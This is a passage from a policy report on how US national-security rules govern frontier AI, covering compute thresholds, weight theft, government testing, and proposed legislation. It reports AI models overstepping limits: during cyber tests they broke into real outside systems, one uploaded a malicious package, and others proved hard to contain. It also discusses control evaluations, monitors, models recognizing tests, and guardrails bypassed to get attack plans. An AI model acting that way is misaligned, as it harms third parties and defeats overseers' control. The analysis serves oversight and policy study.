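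Developers can also get more ability from less training through distillation, in which they train a model on a stronger model's answers. In 2026 Trump ordered agencies, in NSPM-11, to help companies defend against "malicious distillation attacks". His choice of a cyber benchmark for covered frontier models also suggests that his officials did not trust compute to identify the dangerous ones.

Fine-tuning causes a similar problem. Cyber Command would more likely have a contractor adapt a commercial model than train one from scratch. If the contractor trained a model of the same size on another 100 billion tokens of hacking examples, it would add 6 × 10^23 operations, or 0.2 percent of the original training. This fine-tuning could do more than the original training to make the model dangerous in this field, but it would barely count under a rule based only on total compute.

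The main argument against relying on use is that harm can occur before a model is used. A spy could copy the weights during training, before Cyber Command fields the model. Models can also cause damage during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The contractor could make the same mistake with its copy of the enemy's network before any agency had to assess the model.

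Waiting until after training also makes it harder to reject a model. Once the government has paid for months of training, an official who finds a serious fault has to recommend either discarding the model or accepting the fault. Approval before training would let the official ask for better security or different data while changes were still cheap.

Compute is a weak guide to how dangerous a model is, which is a reason not to measure danger by it. This is a weaker objection to Biden's use of compute, which was to decide which companies had to answer questions. A threshold would miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones, but the developer of a harmless model would only have to file a report. Officials could also add other triggers, such as a high score on a test of hacking ability.

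The government hardly needs a threshold for the contractor's model, because it knows from the contract that the model is for breaking into networks. The Pentagon already uses purpose to decide which autonomous weapons need approval before formal development, regardless of how much computing power went into them. It could extend that review to AI for offensive cyber operations and require it before training starts.

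## Which frontier-scale risks do the rules reach?

No current rule requires approval to train a frontier model, so national-security agencies deal with frontier-scale risks mainly through security, testing and limits on use. The table covers six of these risks.

| Risk | Main current rule | Does it bind? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acts against its operators' intent | NSPM-11: AI must be steerable and controllable | Yes, but only inside the government | A published test, an error limit, a duty to report incidents |
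| Theft of model weights | Rules for classified systems; section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA | Yes for classified copies; rules under section 1513 may not exist yet | The developer's own copy |
| Help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks | Executive Order 14409; testing agreements with developers | No | Nuclear risks, open-weight models, models made only for the government |
| AI that speeds up AI research | None | – | Notice, tests and pauses |
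| Unlawful domestic power | The Constitution and surveillance law; a ban in NSPM-11 | Yes, but outsiders can't enforce NSPM-11 | New uses that existing law doesn't address |
| Error in nuclear or other escalation decisions | Congress's fiscal 2025 policy statement on nuclear weapons | No penalty | Warnings and advice; non-nuclear escalation |

### Models that act against their operators' intent

If an agency asked an AI agent to find weaknesses in one network, the agent could break into another to try to finish faster. Models did similar things in several tests that AI companies and the UK government reported in 2026.

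The four Anthropic cases all came from tests built by one outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to conceal what they did. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, found three of the cases. Anthropic found the fourth, from January, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

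In the UK case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI's technology was also involved in the attacks. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its testing after restricting internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

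Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An agency that buys a model can fix a bad network connection itself, but it can't easily train those faults out of the model.

Suppose the same thing happened on a classified network. Cyber Command is testing a model on a copy of an enemy's network when a misconfigured connection gives the model access to a live military logistics system. The network's separation from the internet would protect the public, but the model could reach more important systems. The break-in would probably count as a security incident under the ordinary cybersecurity rules for national security systems. NSPM-11 requires that staff be able to monitor and correct the model. But no public AI rule would require Cyber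 Command to tell the developer, search its other test records or stop using the model.

The developer might never find out about the break-in. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to its classified models, so it could not have checked its other models for the same fault. It also could not have reported the break-in to California, even if the incident was serious enough to fall under the state's reporting rule.

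METR's work shows how much a developer's safety case depends on this kind of access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models probably lacked strong covert abilities and were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed. The company also relied on monitoring its own use of the models and restricting what they could do.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, and METR worked only from Anthropic's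 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR's main reason for reassurance would also apply to a classified copy of the same model, because the copy has the same capabilities. Anthropic's monitoring would not cover the copy, so the agency would need its own. No public rule sets a standard for that monitoring or requires an outside review like METR's. Such reviews can cover sensitive work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the agents they used internally.

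AI models' limited capability is reassuring, but that may not last. On November 24, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Outsiders can't judge how serious the problems were. If an agency put such a model on a classified network, it would have to follow NSPM-11's rules on testing and control. But the agency would decide for itself whether the model had passed, while under orders to give staff the newest models quickly.

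### Can a test show that a model is steerable and controllable?

Agencies could turn both words into measurements. To test steerability, they could give a model thousands of tasks with clear limits, such as staying inside one network, include shortcuts that would break those limits, and count the violations.

To test controllability, testers would examine the people and software around the model. They could instruct the model to attempt a forbidden side task in some runs, then measure how many attempts the monitors caught and how long staff took to stop the model. AI-safety researchers call this a control evaluation.

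The two results together give an estimate of what an agency would miss in daily use:

unnoticed violations = tasks × violation rate × share of violations that monitors miss

Suppose Pentagon staff give a model a million tasks a day. If it breaks a limit once in 1,000 tasks and the monitors miss 1 percent of violations, ten violations a day go unnoticed.

Testers need many runs to show that violations are rare. A model that breaks a limit once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a violation, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. Testers therefore need about 3,000 clean runs to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. They need far fewer runs to identify a model that often breaks limits, as the UK institute's 43 runs showed.

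But these figures apply only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited because models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and because some misalignment may appear only in particular situations. A model could pass 3,000 office tasks and still misbehave when an operation is about to fail. NSPM-11 also requires robustness, which includes performance "outside intended operating conditions". This makes the problem harder because testers can try only some of the unusual conditions a model might face.

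No established method can show that a frontier model will stay steerable in every situation. Existing methods can show that a model fails, estimate how often it fails under stated conditions, and confirm that staff can shut it down. In CFR's assessment of NSPM-11, Vinh Nguyen wrote that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". Trump told agencies in the memorandum to prioritize research on steerability and controllability. He also ordered standard testing methods by October 3. These may make steerability easier to verify, but they are not public.

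Until better methods exist, an agency could set limits for each use on the violation rate, the share of violations that monitors miss, and the time it takes to stop the model. An agent that can change a live network would need much stricter limits than a chatbot that drafts emails.

### Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copy. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. In a government setting, the thief might be an employee with access to a classified server or a foreign spy at the supplier.

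The rules most strongly protect the government's own copy of a model. Staff need clearances, the network is separate from the internet, and removing classified data without permission is a crime. But the supplier may keep nearly the same weights on less secure commercial servers, where a spy could try to steal them instead. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA should eventually extend binding security rules to contractors that develop or host AI for the Pentagon. Those rules would still not cover a developer that does no defense work.

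For other companies, the federal government mostly offers help. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies by October 3. The White House text suggests sharing intelligence about threats, helping vet staff, running joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems, and improving security at data centers. This could help considerably, since the National Security Agency knows more about foreign spies than most companies do. But a company can decline, and the public text sets no minimum level of protection for model weights.

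A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights. The White House said in April that Chinese laboratories had submitted millions of queries to American models to replicate them, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. An isolated classified copy is hard to attack this way, but the public version of the same model is much more exposed.

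### Help with attacks

In November, Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that GAO investigators got detailed attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the companies' guardrails. An attacker with a plan still needs materials, skill and a chance to act, but the finding shows that a user can get dangerous help without a stolen model.

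Agencies have particular reasons to want fewer guardrails. A biodefense laboratory has to ask about pathogens, and Cyber Command has to ask how to break into networks. If a developer relaxes a model's refusals for this work, a disloyal employee or a hacker with an employee's password could get more help from it than from the public version.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in its August report an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. On a classified network, the agency would have to find such a gap itself.

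The public text of NSPM-11 doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Criminal law still prohibits helping with an attack, and agencies could test for dangerous abilities under their general duty to test AI. The government's more specific efforts are all voluntary for developers.

### How does the government test frontier models now?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, still tests models under agreements with major developers. It evaluates them before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm expected the tests under Executive Order 14409 to build on these evaluations.

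Under that order, which Trump signed in June, the National Security Agency leads a separate voluntary review of models' cyber abilities, based on a secret benchmark. The government and the developer can also jointly choose which trusted partners get early access to a model.

The Energy Department's position is less clear. Its duties under NSM-25 to test for nuclear, biological and chemical risks ended when Trump rescinded the memorandum. The testing section of the June order covers only cyber capabilities and does not name the department. NSPM-11 includes the department in the security partnerships with willing companies, so it may still run joint exercises. It could also continue its nuclear tests under other authority, but neither the order nor NSPM-11 requires them.

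The framework for these reviews is still secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August officials would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Trump's advisers told more than ten companies at a meeting on August 4 that the tests would not yet cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That is a serious gap, because a developer can't withdraw such a model after release. Trump told agencies in NSPM-11 to consider open-source AI, so they may adopt models that the framework leaves out.

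The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's records. In September the government released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Around the end of October, the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't tell which models the government has tested under the framework, or how those models performed.

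Still, the government has acted forcefully in individual cases. 高's article reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, with officials approving each one. These measures show that the government can restrict a model when it wants to, but a company can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and Congress can't easily check whether officials treat competitors alike.

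In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes the concentration of power in the director of the National Security Agency, who both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, without outside validation. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. These centers could catch technical errors, but the Pentagon sponsors several of them, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

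Members of both parties want stronger rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said the voluntary reviews gave AI companies a "free pass", according to The Next Web. Roll Call (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported the order but wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring. His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to set up a program to evaluate advanced AI.

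Even a mandatory review before release would miss some military models, because a company that built a model only for classified work might never release it to anyone else. The agency buying the model could test it thoroughly, but the June order would not require it to.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A government contractor could use one model to design, train and test the next. If each model sped up development of the next, staff might still be testing one version when a much stronger one was ready. Faults could also pass from model to model. On a classified project, few outsiders would know how fast the work was moving.

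No public national-security rule requires an agency to report such a speedup, or to slow down in order to test the results. Congress has asked the AI Futures Steering Committee to forecast how advanced models will develop, but its report isn't due until January 31, 2027. NSM-25 had at least included automated development of dangerous models among the subjects of its voluntary tests.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the risk deserves attention. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By then the models scored near the maximum on the company's best task-based tests, so those tests could no longer measure how fast the models were improving.

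According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much more access for this assessment than for its misalignment review, but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An agency would have similar reasons to keep such evidence secret, but it could still report to the intelligence or defense committees how much of its AI research was done by AI.

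On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord could cover work inside a company before any release. But it is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

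### Unlawful power at home

A president who wanted to track political opponents once needed many analysts, any of whom could refuse or report it to an inspector general. A small loyal team could now use a capable model to read millions of messages and identify the organizers of a lawful protest.

The Constitution and surveillance statutes already forbid much of this, and they bind the president. But victims can rarely enforce them, and NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance adds little. In an essay published by CFR, Nguyen argues that Congress should put the ban into statute and set the limits itself rather than leave them to the executive branch.

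Steerability can make this risk worse, because a perfectly steerable model pursues whatever objectives its operators give it, including unlawful ones. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as serving "a lawful objective", and AI must operate within the law, but the model's operators would usually decide what is lawful. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but no public rule requires a model to refuse such orders, or to keep a record that an inspector general can read and the operators can't delete.

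The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause would not necessarily stop a developer from training a model to refuse unlawful orders, since this could be done without prohibiting any lawful use. But a model often lacks the facts to judge whether an order is legal, and might block a lawful operation. Keeping a protected record would avoid that problem, because the model could carry out the order and leave the legal judgment to someone independent.

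### Nuclear warnings and other escalation

AI could contribute to a nuclear war without controlling a weapon. A model might misclassify a satellite launch as a missile attack, or summarize an ambiguous warning for the president as if it were certain. Neither Congress's policy statement nor the public text of NSPM-11 covers such warnings, though NSPM-11's classified annex might.

Even less law covers smaller steps that could start or widen a war. For example, an AI agent might disable a power station that also supplies an enemy's nuclear command, leading the enemy to expect a nuclear strike. Directive 3000.09 excludes such cyber operations. The law of war and presidential orders would still apply, but neither sets a limit on a model's errors.

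Using one model in several places creates another danger. Suppose two teams check missile warnings, and each wrongly confirms one in 1,000 false alarms. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm about one false alarm in a million. If both rely on the same model and it makes the same mistake for each, the rate could be close to one in 1,000. The president would hear that two teams agreed, even though the second team's check had added almost no evidence.

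NSPM-11's requirement for a variety of suppliers could reduce this danger if agencies used different models for the two checks. But Trump justified the policy as a way to avoid dependence on one company, and the public text doesn't require separate models for warnings. Even models from different companies may share errors, because they learn from much of the same data. People should therefore do at least one of the checks by reading the original sensor data without a model's summary.

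## Can internal rules do the work of civilian regulation?

People who disagree about this question are often arguing about different claims. One is that the government's internal rules are enough for its own AI. Another is that the government can raise standards across the AI industry by setting strict requirements for the AI it buys. A separate dispute is whether outside law could or should cover military AI.

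The White House relies on its own rules. In NSPM-11, Trump wrote that trust in the military rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" from voters to troops. Hegseth has argued that the government, not the supplier, should decide which military uses are lawful, according to Tech Policy Press. Michael Horowitz also thinks human accountability is the right basis for governing military AI, but wants Congress to keep monitoring how the administration applies it.

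Vinh Nguyen argued in an essay for CFR that what governments and enterprises require and buy over the next three years will determine which companies operate at scale, "and on whose terms". A commentary in DefenseScoop (2026) proposed that AI companies meet baseline safety and governance standards before they can contract with the Pentagon.

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that only legislation can survive a change of supplier or president. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to set the legal boundaries and the Pentagon to write the doctrine on human control and auditing. Neither asks for a civilian agency to license military models, which would be a much bigger step.

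### Can the government police its own AI?

The best argument for internal rules is that the military has the motive and the means to find faults. A commander who fields a bad system can lose troops, a battle and their career. The military also has realistic test data. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the Maven software identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent of the time in snow, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. A regulator without access to military imagery could hardly have measured this accuracy.

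Internal rules are also quick to change. A secretary can amend a directive in weeks, while Congress has been working on its fiscal 2027 defense bill since the spring. In mid-November, Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on technology cooperation with Israel from the bill (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

Critics can accept all this and still object that a test protects people only if someone must act on the result. No public rule sets the accuracy that software like Maven must reach before officers use it. The military's motive is also weaker when the people harmed are foreign civilians or Americans under surveillance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that NSPM-11 sets up no oversight or reporting to enforce its bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance.

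A buyer who wants reliable products also needs people and data to check them. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, warns that this year's defense bill would roll back testing requirements and let suppliers disclose less cost data. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's January strategy, argues that officials are gaining authority to waive rules while the purchasing workforce that should check them shrinks.

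Civilian rules also allow waivers, but civilian agencies must publish summaries of them. NSPM-11's supplier waivers are sent only to two White House advisers.

Environmental law offers a compromise. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act lets state and federal officials enforce hazardous-waste rules at military bases. The president can exempt a site for up to a year at a time if the country's "paramount interest" requires it, but must report each exemption to Congress, with the reasons. President Clinton exempted a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, in 1995. Congress could write AI rules the same way, with a narrow exemption for secret work instead of a general one for the military.

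### Can a demanding customer regulate the market?

Defense contracts can govern some company behavior that no federal statute covers. If the Pentagon required a supplier to secure its training servers, the company might protect all its models the same way, because running two security systems would cost more. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments should turn their duties under the law of war into contract rights against manufacturers. A supplier would then have to cooperate with a new legal review whenever updates changed its system enough to require one.

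But a company can refuse government contracts, as Anthropic was willing to do over its two usage limits, and a developer that never sells to the government has no such contracts to lose.

Buying power can also weaken safeguards. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed its own version of the "any lawful use" clause. The draft would bar AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. If suppliers built one model for all government customers, the Pentagon's preference for fewer refusals could spread well beyond the military.

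Tillipman's account of OpenAI's Pentagon deal shows how weak a contract can be in place of public law. OpenAI announced amendments within days of the deal, after a public backlash that included a user boycott. The new text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman notes that this might not cover information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. If the government breaks such a term, a supplier under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep working and seek money later. The dispute can take months or years, by which time the surveillance will already have happened.

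OpenAI says its strongest protection is technical, because it runs the model in its own cloud and can block forbidden uses. That could work better than a lawsuit, but it conflicts with NSPM-11's requirement that no supplier be able to prevent use of a system without the government's approval.

### Five criteria

Five criteria help compare internal rules with civilian law: whom and what a rule covers, whether a model's capability triggers it, whether anyone independent verifies compliance, what happens after a breach, and how long the rule is likely to last.

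| Instrument | Coverage | Capability trigger | Independent verification | Consequences | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | AI that national-security agencies adopt | None | None required outside the executive branch | Discipline; lost contracts for suppliers | Until a president changes it |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Ability to select targets | Pentagon testers; reports to Congress | Refused approval; discipline | In force since 2012, with rewrites |
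| Contract terms | One supplier's product | Only if the parties add one | Only if the parties add it | Termination or damages | Until the contract changes or ends |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | The Pentagon's AI and some contractors | None for its main duties | Briefings to Congress | Hearings and funding cuts | Until Congress acts; some parts expire |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 10^26 training operations | No outside audit | Fines of up to $1 million | Until California or Congress changes it |
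| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | 10^25 training operations | The Commission can evaluate models | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Until EU legislators change it |

The internal rules are strongest in covering the government's own AI, most of which the developer laws leave out, and weakest on independent verification. Directive 3000.09 has a clear capability trigger, but it applies only to weapons. The secret cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 comes closer to a trigger for general-purpose models, but companies can decline to take part.

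Civilian law has serious gaps too. California can fine a company just large enough to face most of its law's duties no more than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. No state requires outside audits yet, and the exemptions for federal activity and defense leave out much of the military's AI. If Congress abolished the internal rules, these laws could not replace them.

Civilian rules are not necessarily more durable than internal ones. Biden's order that companies report large training runs lasted less than 15 months, while NSM-25 lasted about 19. Both were executive actions, so Trump could end either with a signature. Durability depends more on whether a rule is an executive action or a statute.

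### Why did Directive 3000.09 outlast NSM-25?

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 under President Obama, and it has remained in force, with revisions, under Trump, Biden and Trump again. It probably survived partly because a deputy secretary signed it, so it was never closely identified with one president, whereas NSM-25 grew out of an AI order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. It probably also survived because it helps the military itself. Program managers want a clear route to approval, and commanders want weapons that attack the right target. By contrast, many of the 2024 Framework's safeguards mainly protected people outside the agencies that had to do the paperwork.

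The directive's light burden may matter even more. It bans no weapon, and no weapon went to senior review under it in its first six years, so few officials had reason to fight it. Its long life is therefore weak evidence that an agency will keep a rule that seriously restricts it. Congress has also made the directive harder to drop quietly by requiring a briefing on any change.

### Military nuclear reactors

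The United States has regulated nuclear reactors both from inside and from outside the agencies that wanted them. The Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian agency, but that was not enough to make it a reliable regulator. It had to promote nuclear power and regulate its safety at the same time, as *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) describes. In 1956 its expert advisers warned that they lacked the information to be sure a planned reactor in Michigan would be safe. The commission withheld their report from Congress's atomic energy committee and the state's governor, then issued a conditional construction permit. In 1974 Congress separated promotion from regulation and gave safety to the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

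Military reactors can still operate without an NRC license if the president authorizes it. The Army ran eight between 1957 and 1976. For each, the operator wrote a hazards report, which the Atomic Energy Commission reviewed but did not publish. One of the reactors, SL-1 in Idaho, exploded in January 1961, killing its three crew members, after one of them pulled a control rod out too far by hand. A tougher reviewer might have rejected a design in which pulling out a single rod could cause an explosion.

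Five years later, in a June 1966 letter that the NRC has published, a safety committee told the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman that the Pentagon's safety groups played an "in-house" role. The committee wanted the commission to have clear responsibility for reviewing military reactors.

The Navy, which also sets its own reactor safety standards, has a much better record and says it has never had a reactor accident. In March 1979, the civilian industry had its worst accident, at Three Mile Island. A month later, the NRC asked its staff to compare its licensing of reactor operators with the Navy's training, according to *Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs* (Denton, 1979).

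The Navy's program has unusual legal protection. President Reagan set out its structure in a 1982 executive order, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. One technically qualified director controls reactor design, training and safety for an eight-year term, with direct access to the secretaries of energy and the Navy. Neither secretary can end the term early without the other's agreement. In 1984 Congress provided that the order would "remain in force until changed by law", so a later president can't revoke it alone.

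Congress could protect NSPM-11's requirements on testing and control with a similar sentence. Nguyen has asked Congress to put the memorandum's assurance and accountability mechanisms into law. But a statute would also preserve the memorandum's vague definitions unless Congress improved them first.

Copying the Navy's structure would be harder. The Navy controls a reactor from design to disposal, while the Pentagon buys models that companies trained for other customers. A serious reactor leak is also easier to detect than a pattern of mistaken targets. The Pentagon would need a protected official with enough technical staff to test models and the power to keep a bad one out of service.

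Trump has let internal approval replace part of the civilian review of nuclear reactors. In May 2025 he ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up its review of designs that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has already tested, and to examine only the risks those departments have "not already addressed". The change avoids duplicate work, but a reactor that is acceptable on a remote base may not be acceptable near a city. A future law could similarly let an AI company skip a civilian test if the National Security Agency had already tested for the same dangers.

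### Proposed reforms

Senators introduced several military AI bills in 2026 that go beyond writing Directive 3000.09 into law.

| Proposal | Main change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Frontier AI contractors must report serious incidents | They may not see what happens on classified networks |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans three military uses of AI | Officials would interpret key terms |
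| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act (Schiff) | Names an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements; requires tests with realistic civilian presence | One commander might answer for hundreds of targets |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act (Kelly and Cotton) | Makes the Pentagon study how AI affects operators' skills and judgment | A study does not limit use |

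Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would do the most for outside verification. Contractors would have 72 hours to report a security breach, such as theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report worrying behavior by a model, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026). The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress, so Congress should learn of a stolen model within ten days of the contractor noticing the theft.

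A supplier that can't see the Pentagon's prompts can't report misbehavior that appears only in response to them, so the Pentagon would need its own duty to report. The House defense bill would create an incident-reporting program inside the department, which could meet that need if the reports also went to Congress and the developer.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance, according to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). It would also ban autonomous weapons from killing without appropriate human judgment. The secretary could waive that last ban in "extraordinary circumstances", but only if the weapon made no more errors than a trained person doing a similar job. A weapon that recognized tanks as poorly as Maven did in its early tests would not qualify for a waiver, because it would be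 wrong 40 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for people.

González told Responsible Statecraft that the bill left "appropriate" undefined, a loophole that could make the law meaningless. Klare, who also spoke to the outlet, thought the exceptions were strict but conceded that a determined Pentagon would always find a way around Congress. The Senate's defense bill includes the three bans without the waiver. This is stricter on paper, but officials may not need a waiver if they can decide for themselves how much judgment is appropriate.

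The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a firmer rule. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks Congress to require that a person approve each target, with enough time and information for "genuine judgment". Applied literally, that rule would disable a ship's automatic defense against missiles. Gillibrand's bill avoids this problem by exempting local defense.

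Any law that tells the Pentagon to write its own standards faces a different objection. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* argues that whether such a law has any effect depends on later work inside the executive branch, and gives section 1513 on AI security as an example. Outright bans and fixed reporting deadlines are less vulnerable to this problem because Congress can more easily see whether the Pentagon has complied.

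None of these four bills, as their sponsors and Just Security describe them, would require a developer to notify anyone before training a frontier model. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could also specify what companies must or must not build into the AI they sell to the government, but that would apply only to government suppliers. To cover every frontier developer, Congress would need a law that applied to companies with or without defense contracts, and inspectors with security clearances for the models those companies supplied in secret.
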